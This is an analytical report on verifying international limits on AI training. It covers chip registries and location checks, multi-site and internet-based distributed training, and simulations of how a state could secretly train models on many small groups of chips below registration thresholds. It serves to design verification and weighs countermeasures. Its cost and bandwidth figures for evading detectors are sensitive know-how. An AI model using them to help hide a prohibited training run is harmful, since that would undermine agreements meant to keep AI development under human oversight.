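The companies would report twice a year and share data much as banks exchange warnings about fraud. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as moderately effective. Their paper concerns US export controls. As of July 2026, those controls did not directly regulate access to cloud computing, so the audits would need new rules and the cooperation of every large provider.

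### Finding chips that nobody declared

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. They estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think this is too little for power use to reveal a secret site. Around 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity above 10 megawatts, and most of the electricity data centres use goes to work unrelated to AI. Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips, so a verifier could count the chips as they leave the factories.

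A registry that starts with new chips would miss the millions of older ones that operators already own. The whereabouts of some chips are also unknown. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in two years, over four times the number in the 20-site example. A registry could reveal that chips are missing, but not where they are or what they are training.

Location checks could narrow the search. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. At the speed of light in optical fibre, a reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. They rate the method as highly effective, but note that operators can distort the timing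 and that the method cannot track chips in transit or storage.

Rahman, whose study of countermeasures appears below, is less optimistic because many installed chips lack the necessary firmware and cannot receive it. The two assessments are compatible. Researchers have built a basic version of the firmware for the H100, and NVIDIA is developing its own for newer chips, but an operator could still use older chips or chips from other makers.

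US law may soon require such checks on some chips. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have gone to prohibited destinations. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Act is one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements.

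On December 3, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed measures on chip sales to China that committee members want in the defence bill. Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it would do little to verify an agreement that also binds the United States. The text that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, but not chips inside the United States. It also lets the government choose "periodic" audits instead of location signals, and does not require the audits to come at short notice.

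A cheaper check works on any chip with a serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that officials pick chips at random from a registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby embassy or similar office. The disruption should be small, since one study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips found that the data centre already replaced about 0.45% of them each year. Prompt delivery is good evidence that a chip was in the right country, but it doesn't show what the chip was used for.

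Inspectors can see more, but they can also be deceived. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro shipped servers to China and then showed inspectors non-working replicas. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works and check its labels for tampering. They also cite Iraq, where international inspectors concentrated on particular nuclear facilities and failed to detect a secret weapons programme. The inspectors' agency later began to use a much wider range of information about each country. A verifier would be wise to do the same, even with full access to declared data centres.

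### How Rahman rates the countermeasures

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) considers a harder case than the 20 large sites, in which an operator trains on many groups of chips, each small enough to avoid registration under the draft treaty. Rahman rates six countermeasures against private operators and against states, and estimates the burden on everyone else.

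| Countermeasure | Against non-state operators | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
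| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

The ratings are Rahman's judgements, not test results. None of the measures rates higher than medium against a state. Rahman says that no single one would defeat a determined state and recommends combining them.

The very low rating for traffic monitoring applies to a different situation from the one in which Seferis and Fist expect exchanges between sites to be easy to detect. They have cloud companies measuring the traffic of known customers, whereas Rahman has internet providers searching encrypted traffic for sites that nobody has identified. At the scale Rahman considers, each site could send less than 40 megabits per second, which an ordinary American home connection can carry. The bandwidth caps in the table would also apply to such connections, so they are much more intrusive than the interconnect limits that Sarbakysh and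 Moskvin tested inside a data centre.

Whistleblowers become more useful as a run spreads out, because each extra site needs people to buy, install and repair equipment. Rahman takes as a model a US programme that pays people who report financial crime 10–30% of the resulting penalties. The Senate has passed a bill to create a similar programme for violations of chip export rules. The rating against states is low because insiders abroad are hard to reach and protect. A state could also staff 20 sites with people it trusts, though staffing thousands that way would be much harder.

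Rahman considers financial investigation well suited to the problem, though it isn't in the table. The hardware for a run of 10^26 FLOP on small groups of chips would cost several billion dollars, and a private company in a market economy could hardly hide purchases of that size. Rahman does not make the same claim about governments.

As a precedent for short-notice inspections, Rahman cites the United States and Russia, which visited each other's nuclear facilities up to 18 times a year. Inspecting one site could produce evidence about the others. But training runs that use the newer methods can continue after losing a site, so Rahman advises verifiers to inspect all suspected sites at the same time.

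### The proposed memory threshold

The draft treaty's registration limit of 16 H100s is based only on computing speed. Rahman proposes adding a limit of 1,280 GB of high-speed chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some other chips have more memory for the same speed, so groups of them can hold larger models without reaching the computing-speed limit.

Memory matters because each island normally holds a complete copy of the model. If training takes about 14 bytes of memory per weight, 1,280 GB is enough for roughly 91 billion weights. Rahman estimates that the limit would have three effects:

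- The largest model that fits in one unregistered group would fall from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion.
- An operator would need about five times as many groups to produce a model of the same quality.
- The cost of secretly training a model with 10^25 FLOP would rise by roughly 50%.

MIRI wrote in an earlier post that the change would nearly double the cost, so the later figure is lower. These estimates come from a simulator that Rahman fitted to experiments with at most 16 islands, and the real effects could differ considerably.

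A 50% increase probably wouldn't stop a government. The larger number of sites may matter more, because each one adds staff, purchases and another address for inspectors to find. The threshold wouldn't affect the 20-site example, since a site with 5,000 H100s already has more than 300 times the registration limit.

### Would monitoring remain manageable?

Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that "even small progress" in distributed training could force verifiers to use "very invasive monitoring". If a run that needs 100,000 chips has to be in one place, inspectors need to watch only the sites that can hold that many. If the run can be split across 20 sites, they have to watch every site that can hold 5,000 chips, and perhaps much smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart add that a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford to pay 30% more to split a run. They think a verifier might,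 in the best case, need to watch only the 50 largest data centres in the world, but they expect the number to be much higher.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, think such fears are overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only around a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier training, no matter how many buildings they spread it across. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases and have cloud companies share records of their largest customers. The article adds that even the smaller data centres would be too large to hide, and that connecting them would require conspicuous work on fibre-optic cables.

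The ownership argument is strong for domestic regulation. If one company owns all 20 sites, the regulator can demand a single set of accounts, and the location of the chips hardly matters. The argument is weaker for an agreement between rival states, because a government that wants to cheat could direct several companies or use its own chips, and would have no reason to share the records. Scher and Thiergart assume such a government, which explains much of the disagreement.

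The argument from cables is weaker now that Google DeepMind has trained a model across four US regions on links that existing connections could provide. A verifier who looked for new cables could miss such a run. Transformer warns that reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges between chips, so its growing role could make training easier to distribute and harder for governments to track.

The number of owners to monitor also depends on the threshold. Few organisations have the roughly 29,000 H100s needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, but many more companies, universities and government agencies could own or rent the roughly 290 needed for 10^24. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach the same ability falls each year to about a third of the previous year's level. An agreement meant to limit what models can do would therefore have to lower its threshold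 over time, and the list of owners to monitor would grow even if distributed training made no further progress.

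## How close spread-out training comes to frontier scale

Distributed training matters to a verifier only if operators can use it to build the models that an agreement would limit. Large developers already can, since Google and OpenAI have both trained leading models on more than one cluster. Groups that train over the internet are far behind, and their largest published run used about a thousandth of the computation of a leading model from 2025.

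### Three meanings of "frontier scale"

"Frontier scale" may refer to a training run's total computation, the number of chips it uses, or what the finished model can do.

The usual reference point for computation is Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a study by Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, implies that training it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and calls this the largest training run up to then. Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would compute equally fast. By its count, the largest single site in May 2026 was Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, with about 760,000. Capability has no agreed unit, so researchers compare models by their scores on standard tests.

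| Meaning | Reference point | One developer's linked data centres | Largest published internet run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Grok 4: about 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Leading models, but the totals are not public | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Chips | Prometheus: about 760,000 H100-equivalents | Microsoft's two linked sites: about 1.2 million | About 2,000 H100-equivalents |
| Capability | The best models of the day | GPT-4.5 was among the best when it came out | Close to Llama 2, a model from 2023 |

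The legal thresholds are now a poor guide to frontier scale, because a distributed run can cross them and still be far from the frontier. GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Atlanta site could complete 23 runs of that size every month. If each H100-equivalent sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a site the size of Prometheus passes the EU's 10^25 threshold in about nine hours and California's 10^26 threshold in less than four days.

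### What large developers have confirmed

Google's first Gemini model is the best-documented case. Google trained it across several sites, with several clusters at each, according to company statements cited in *multicluster training*, a page of technical notes. Each group of 4,096 chips held one copy of the model, and the copies trained synchronously, even across data centres. The number of sites and the distances between them are unclear, according to Transformer. Google later split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several buildings in the same way. Epoch AI suspects that those buildings were close together, perhaps on one campus.

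OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters to train GPT-4.5. In a paper on power management, OpenAI mentions jobs that fill "multiple datacenters in the same grid". This suggests that the sites in such a job can be fairly close together, although OpenAI doesn't say in the paper where it trained GPT-4.5.

Microsoft has built for much longer distances. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated fibre network that lets its Fairwater data centres in the two places work on a single training job. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* puts them roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart. Microsoft says it built them so far apart because of the availability of land and power. Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta site has about 769,000 H100-equivalents and that the Wisconsin site had about 450,000 in spring 2026. Together they have more computing power than any single site had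 at the time.

But Microsoft did not name any model trained across both sites. When it announced the link in November 2025, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, said of training across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". Microsoft, Google and OpenAI still do not seem to have publicly confirmed that any leading model of late 2026 was trained across distant regions.

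NVIDIA has shown that distance alone need not slow training much. It trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips, first in one data centre and then in two about 1,000 kilometres apart, and reports that the divided run kept over 96% of the original speed. Smaller customers can now rent a similar arrangement. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, describes a commercial service that presents two data centres 83 kilometres apart as one cluster.

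The large developers' fast private networks also reduce their need for low-communication methods. Microsoft says its network between data centres can carry up to 400 terabits per second. One gradient of a trillion-parameter model is 16 terabits, so a tenth of that capacity could carry it in 0.4 seconds. With such a connection, an operator can synchronise at every step, so each site would keep its power rhythm unless the operator smooths it. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes software, chip settings and on-site energy storage that smooth the power draw to protect the grid.

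Google DeepMind's 12-billion-parameter research model, trained across four US regions, is still the clearest confirmed case of a large developer using low-communication training between distant sites.

Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside Prometheus* that Meta trained its Muse models, including Muse Wonder, at a single site in Ohio. The site has hundreds of thousands of chips in several linked buildings, and Meta plans to expand it to about a million chips, "all functioning in lockstep". Although the cluster is co-located, a verifier would need to meter several buildings.

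The resilience of islands may give operators less reason to switch to them than the simulations behind Decoupled DiLoCo suggest, at least for clusters of the size Meta used. The simulations assumed that each chip fails about once a year, or once in 8,760 chip-hours. Meta's training runs had one interruption per 47,000 chip-hours, about a fifth of that rate, and spent more than 85% of pre-training time on useful work.

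### A ten-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Electricity is a stronger reason to spread training across sites. Epoch AI examined whether a developer could train one model with 10 gigawatts, compared with the 1.5 gigawatts that xAI planned for its Colossus data centre. It imagined a data centre beside each of 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, which each had 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre ring of optical fibre would connect the data centres.

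The sites would hold about 3.7 million chips and could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and 2,000 trillion tokens of training data. It also assumed ordinary synchronisation at every step, so the sites would have to exchange gradients quickly.

The time available depends on the batch size, the number of tokens the model processes before each update. Very large batches bring little extra benefit, and Epoch AI estimated the useful limit at 1.1 billion tokens. This gives

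number of updates = 2,000 trillion / 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million

time per update = 100 days / 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds

To lengthen the run by no more than 5%, each exchange must take less than about a quarter of a second. Light needs 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. The gradient is 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits each, so with a link of 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second the exchange takes

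0.024 + (72 × 10^12 × 16) / (6 × 10^15) ≈ 0.22 seconds

Such a link has 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost only $410 million, compared with roughly $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the racks of chips. The training run would take at most five days longer than at a single site.

The study is a calculation, and nobody has built such a network. But it shows that a developer with enough money could distribute a frontier run without any low-communication method. A verifier would have little trouble finding the sites, since even the smallest would draw 300 megawatts. That site would perform about 3% of the work, or 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 15 times California's threshold.

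Epoch AI nevertheless expected companies to prefer single large campuses. Every extra site needs its own permits, and long links add points of failure. A single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that communicate more. Epoch AI noted, in favour of several sites, that utilities are reluctant to commit several gigawatts to one customer. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid were also taking over 55 months.

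According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. This growth weakens the incentive to spread training across sites, because a developer can do next year's larger run at next year's larger site. However, the computation used in frontier training was growing faster, at about five times a year when Epoch AI measured it in 2025. If both trends continued, the largest runs would outgrow the largest sites by about half each year. Longer runs and more efficient use of the chips could make up some of the difference.

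Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that power and cooling limits are already pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centres. Google, Cisco and Marvell are among the companies working on networks to connect the data centres. This is compatible with Meta's experience, since a cluster can become too large for one building long before it is too large for a campus.

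### Training over the internet

Small companies and volunteers have no private fibre and no gigawatt sites. Their largest published internet run, as of May 2026, was Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. With 72.7 billion parameters, this comes to

6 × (72.7 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

or about half the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

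Anyone with at least eight B200 chips could join or leave at any time, and a payment system rewarded useful work. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 weight differences. It kept a record of what it had not sent and added most of it to the next round, so the information arrived late instead of disappearing. Each transmitted difference took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to mark its position. Averaged over the whole model, that is

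64 × (2 + 12) / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per weight

The full update was therefore about 2 GB, compared with 145 GB at two bytes per weight. This compresses the update much more than Streaming DiLoCo's 4-bit numbers do. Even so, sending 2 GB would use up the whole hourly allowance in the byte-count alarm that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested. Each participant also had to download every other participant's update.

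Covenant-72B had many owners, but its training run still had points of central control where a regulator could have started if it wanted to stop the run. A validator program tested whether each update improved the model and chose which ones to merge. All the updates passed through the storage service of one cloud company, Cloudflare.

The table compares the run with two earlier models trained over the internet and with Llama 2, which Meta trained conventionally. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%.

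| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Computation (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 |
| Consilience (unfinished) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 (one cluster) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 |

When Lidin and colleagues tested Consilience, its training had used nearly five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1's, but it scored lower on all seven of their tests. Ranking the two models by FLOP count alone would have put them in the wrong order.

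Covenant-72B did better than Llama 2 on two of the seven tests and worse on five, using a little over half as much computation. Lidin and colleagues conclude that training over the internet can approach the quality of ordinary training at similar scale. That seems right, but they acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. Covenant-72B learned from a newer collection of web text, which could have made up for some loss from the training method. An ordinary run at the same size on the same data would show how large that loss is, but it would take about as much computation as the original.

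Training Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much computation as training Covenant-72B. The developers of the leading models of late 2026 have not published their totals. If frontier training runs kept growing fivefold each year after Grok 4, the largest would now use around 4 × 10^27 FLOP, about 8,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

### Can internet training catch up?

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the computation used in the largest internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year at the frontier. At those rates, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI considers internet training at frontier scale technically feasible, but doubts that the groups training this way will gather enough chips this decade.

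Two comparisons suggest how far internet training projects could grow. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. At that speed, a network could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4's, in 100 days. The Bitcoin network, a more generous comparison, has equipment worth around $30 billion. The same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin miners receive a steady income, and no internet training project has yet offered payments on that scale.

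Splitting training across more groups of chips also makes it less efficient. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as dividing the computation by 1.5. If this held for every further eightfold increase, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computation as a single cluster to get the same result.

Growth since then looks slower than the trend. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect had released about 16 months earlier. That is growth of just under five times a year, no faster than at the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence, and a single large project could change this estimate. Prime Intellect did reinforcement learning over the internet for INTELLECT-2, but used one central cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger fine-tuning and reinforcement learning project.

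Most of this is reassuring for an agreement that covers only the largest models. It's less reassuring for the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a run using about twice as much compute as Covenant-72B would cross it.

### Rahman's simulation

The internet projects train openly, and their size depends on how many people want to join. Rahman's May 2026 simulation models a well-funded developer that trains in secret, on groups of chips that are each below the draft treaty's registration limit. The developer has ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second and up to 740 days to train.

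The simulator starts with all the arithmetic that the chips perform and reduces it in two stages:

equivalent computation = total computation × η

quality-adjusted computation = equivalent computation × χ

The factor η measures how much worse the training is than in a single cluster. The largest loss occurs because copies of the model drift apart as they train on different data. This wastes around 10% of the computation with few copies, but can waste 85% with many. Synchronising less often wastes another 2–10%, and compressing the updates wastes about 1%. Having to divide one copy of the model among several groups causes a further loss.

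A separate factor, χ, accounts for the limited memory of a small group of chips, which forces the developer to train a smaller model for longer than would be ideal. The quality-adjusted figure is the computation that a single cluster would need to produce an equally good model of the ideal size.

| Target | Estimated hardware cost | Quality-adjusted computation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (draft treaty) | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
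| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| GPT-5, about 6.6 × 10^25 | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California's SB 53) | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Crossing a threshold is much easier than building a model as good as a single cluster could produce with the same computation. Between the EU and California thresholds, the cost rises more than a hundredfold, but the quality-adjusted computation rises only about threefold. The $3.8 billion buys a model about as good as a single cluster could produce with the computation used to train GPT-4. Better training methods would probably make it more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, but its quality-adjusted computation is only about a twenty-fourth of Grok 4's total.

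Rahman's conclusion that such training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models" goes further than the simulation supports. In the attempt to match GPT-5, the quality-adjusted figure is less than a third of the target. Rahman points out, though, that the adjustment is too harsh in some cases, because developers often choose to train small models for longer so that they have a model that is cheaper to run.

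The costs also depend heavily on internet speed. For a 10^25 FLOP training run, the estimated cost rises from $31 million to $119 million at 30 megabits per second, and to $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second. At 100 megabits per second, spreading the hardware out costs about three times as much as using one cluster.

### How far the simulation extrapolates

Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. The simulated runs extrapolate from these results to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B provides a check at an intermediate size. Its participants spent 94.5% of their time computing, and its compression worked better than Rahman had first assumed. Rahman also treats the similarity between Covenant-72B's scores and Llama 2's as support for the simulator, but this is weaker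 evidence because the two models' training data differed.

The three estimates become less certain as the runs get larger. A run of 10^24 FLOP is about twice the size of Covenant-72B and needs very few groups, so it involves little extrapolation. A run of 10^25 FLOP is about 20 times the size of Covenant-72B, and a run of 10^26 is about 200 times. The highest estimate is especially uncertain because it also depends on using thousands of groups and dividing the model between them. With more cautious assumptions about that division, the quality-adjusted computation on 2,000 groups falls by 49%. The true figures could also be better for the developer, since Rahman generally assumed that efficiency gets worse beyond the tested range and that training methods would not improve.

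Rahman lists three assumptions that favour the evader, including that the developer has enough good training data and that every group finishes its work at the same time. At 10^26 FLOP, enough data means tens of trillions of tokens without repetition. Existing methods can, however, handle late or missing groups.

The third is the length of the run. A developer normally avoids very long runs, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods can finish first. Rahman estimates that the longest sensible run at recent growth rates is about four and a half months. The 740-day limit assumes that a treaty has slowed progress in chips and training methods by more than 75%, and that the developer will risk discovery for two years.

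The hardware behind the two lower cost estimates needs most of the 740 days to reach its targets, so in six months it would do about a quarter of the work. Rahman's argument that a six-month run would still pass the thresholds comfortably can't be true of that hardware. To cross the same thresholds in six months, the developer would need at least three to four times as many chips, which would raise the lowest estimate from $1.6 million to at least $5 million.

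## Must a pilot test distributed training? The argument and the objections

A pilot can show that a detector works on equipment the pilot's builders chose, but an agreement needs a detector that works on whatever training an operator runs, which may be distributed. Whether a pilot has to include distributed training depends on what its builders want to claim afterwards.

### Readiness claims and what they cover

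A readiness claim is a statement that a verification method works well enough for governments to rely on it under specified conditions. A complete claim includes a detection rate, a false-alarm rate, and the conditions under which both apply. Some of those conditions may be outside the method's tested range.

The detection rate has to hold for the layout that is hardest to detect, because the operator picks the layout. If P(ℓ) is the chance of detecting a run with layout ℓ, a verifier can rely only on

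the smallest P(ℓ) among all the layouts that the claim covers

Suppose a detector catches 99% of co-located runs but only 40% of runs divided into islands, and nine out of ten runs are co-located. The detector catches about 93% of runs overall, but an operator who wants to avoid detection can divide a run into islands and escape 60% of the time. The smallest P(ℓ) is unknown until someone measures the rate for islands, however good the other results are.

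Engineers face a similar problem when they put new technology into an aircraft or spacecraft. NASA introduced technology readiness levels in the 1980s, and US agencies now use a version that runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for systems proven in use. The *TRA Guide*, the US Government Accountability Office's handbook for assessors, distinguishes two test environments. At level 6, a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, which reproduces the conditions that matter for its performance. At level 7, it has worked in an operational environment, under the conditions of actual use. Assessors rating a technology at level 6 need to know how the two environments differ.

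NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion* points out that which environment is relevant depends on the application. For computing systems, GAO counts likely attackers and their methods as part of the environment. A relevant environment for training detection should therefore include an operator who might arrange the training to avoid detection. A rack that runs one ordinary job for a cooperative owner doesn't meet that standard, even if leading developers use the same chips.

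Testing a frontier-scale limit in its operational environment would require a real frontier training run, conducted by a government with a reason to hide it, which no pilot can arrange. GAO normally expects technology readiness level 7 before engineers build a technology into a larger system, but it accepts level 6 where an operational test would be impractical, as with some space equipment. The same allowance seems fair for verification. A pilot would then not need a hundred thousand chips, as long as it reproduced the conditions that change when operators distribute training.

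NASA also lowers a proven system's rating to level 5 at first when engineers move it into a new architecture and environment. The rating can return to 6 or 7 if analysis shows that the new conditions are close enough to the old ones. A detector proven on ordinary training in one large cluster would drop in the same way when a verifier applied it to islands at several sites. Today's detectors would drop less, because researchers have tried them only on one or two machines and in simulations, which probably puts them at level 4 or 5 even for ordinary training.

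A system's rating is no higher than that of its weakest part, and may be lower if engineers have never put the parts together. A verifier enforcing a frontier-scale limit needs a detector at each site and a way to work out which sites share a run. If nobody had tried to work out which sites share a run, the system would have a low rating even with an excellent detector.

### The argument

The case for testing spread-out training has four premises.

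1. A claim that a method is ready for frontier scale covers the practical ways of running frontier training.
2. Operators can spread frontier training out at a cost they could bear.
3. Spreading it out may change how well the method detects it.
4. Nobody can yet calculate that change accurately enough to do without a measurement.

So nobody should claim that a verification method is ready for frontier scale until someone has tested it on distributed training. The argument doesn't require this test of a pilot whose builders claim less. It also fails for any method for which one of its premises is false, such as checking a chip's location, which works the same way whatever the chip is training.

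### Limiting the claim to co-located training

The builders of a pilot could avoid the argument by saying that their detector is ready only for ordinary training in one cluster. That claim would be honest and sometimes useful. For example, a company that volunteers to show that it isn't using one of its clusters for training has little reason to reorganise its work to fool a detector.

If a government relied on the narrower claim, which covers only co-located training, to enforce a limit, the verifier would also need some other assurance that the chips were not exchanging updates with another site or working as separate islands. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to stay in a few big data centres if frontier training is unrestricted, but they expect violators of a ban to train covertly, for example by distributing a run widely. The way companies train today is therefore poor evidence of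 how a violator would train under an agreement.

Nuclear inspections in Iraq showed the danger of relying on a narrow check. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on nuclear material that governments had declared, and its regular inspections in Iraq raised no alarm. After the Gulf War, inspectors found a large undeclared programme to enrich uranium for weapons, part of it at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting for years. The earlier inspections had worked as designed, but governments had treated the results as evidence about the whole country.

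The agency began a reform programme in 1993. It tested environmental sampling in several volunteer countries before adopting the method. Inspectors wipe surfaces to collect tiny traces of nuclear material. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol. Countries that accept the protocol declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more places at short notice.

The IAEA's experience supports making precise claims more than testing distributed training in particular. Iraq hid its programme from inspectors, while an operator could do a distributed run entirely at declared sites. Much of the IAEA's remedy was wider legal access, which no detector test can provide. Nuclear work also leaves particles that inspectors can find years later. A finished training run leaves no comparable residue in the building, so a verifier who misses it at the time may be unable to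 detect it later.

### Whether the cost would deter evaders

A pilot can reasonably skip distributed layouts that would be too expensive for anyone to bother with. In Rahman's simulation, for example, an operator who trained on thousands of small, unregistered groups of chips would spend billions of dollars on a model well behind the frontier. But cost is no reason to skip layouts that split a run between several clusters. Google and OpenAI have already trained leading models this way, and NVIDIA lost less than 4% of its training speed when it divided a run between sites 1,000 kilometres apart.

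Experts on nuclear testing decided which kinds of evasion to take seriously by considering how practical each would be. An explosion in a large underground cavity produces much weaker seismic waves, so it is harder for other countries to detect. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the US Congress, concluded that nobody could secretly build a cavity large and strong enough to muffle an explosion of more than about 10 kilotons (roughly the energy of 10,000 tons of TNT). Monitors therefore had to allow for muffling only below that size. The designers of a pilot could similarly test the training layouts that would be practical for a determined operator.

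A verifier could also deliberately slow distributed training, for example with the interconnect limits that Scher and Thiergart suggest placing around groups of, say, 128 chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a reasonable limit might slow training by a factor of 100, which would stretch a 100-day run to 27 years. But an operator could shorten the delay by synchronising less often, so the limit would need to be tested against low-communication training.

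### Signals inside each chip

Every chip in a DiLoCo run still calculates gradients and updates weights, so a sensor on the chip might work as well as before. This objection is physically plausible, and if it is right, a verifier with a sensor on every chip could detect training however the operator had arranged the islands.

However, a detector may miss a signal that is still there. The classifiers that Tom Kimpson moved from one H200 experiment to another made serious errors, even though those two experiments were far more alike than a single-machine job and a frontier run.

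Scher and Thiergart thought a determined state's workloads would probably be difficult to recognise from measurements such as power. They saw better prospects if the verifier had temporary access to the operator's code, because the verifier could then collect correctly labelled examples of the operator's real work. A detector that learned only from ordinary training would have no such examples of training split across islands. A small experiment could supply them, so there is little reason to settle the question by argument.

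The objection doesn't help methods that measure network traffic or a building's power. Infrequent, compressed exchanges would narrow the gap between training and inference traffic about 2,000-fold, by the estimates given earlier. Sarbakysh and Moskvin detected a DiLoCo run, but they call it a "naive bypass attempt" and say they don't know whether an operator could complete a dangerous run with substantially less traffic.

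A test could also strengthen a readiness claim, for instance by confirming that a power meter detects a clear rhythm in the power draw of an island that is the only workload at its site.

### Calculation and emulation

Distance affects a training run only by delaying data, usually limiting bandwidth, and putting the chips behind different power meters. A laboratory can reproduce the first two effects in one building by slowing the connections between islands of chips. This should be enough to test sensors on individual chips, because a chip responds to when its data arrives, not how far it has travelled. It should also work for traffic measurements, if the islands exchange data on the same schedule as they would when far apart.

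Emulation on real chips counts as a test, so it satisfies the argument. Calculation alone is a weaker substitute. GAO accepts calibrated models and simulations alongside test results, and researchers need measurements to calibrate them. For example, whether islands behind one power meter stay aligned depends on how much training step times vary, and nobody has published that figure for a real cluster.

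### How Salmon and Sterling measured muffling

Researchers who studied nuclear explosions in cavities also began with calculations. An ordinary underground explosion melts and deforms the surrounding rock and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, most of the energy goes into raising the gas pressure, the walls spring back undamaged, and the waves are much weaker. Seismologists call this decoupling and measure it with the factor

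D = signal from an ordinary explosion / signal from an equally powerful explosion in a cavity

A network that can identify ordinary explosions down to a yield of Y can identify fully muffled ones only down to about D × Y. If Y is 70 tons, the limit for muffled explosions is about 5 kilotons when D is 72, 9 kilotons when D is 125, and 21 kilotons when D is 300.

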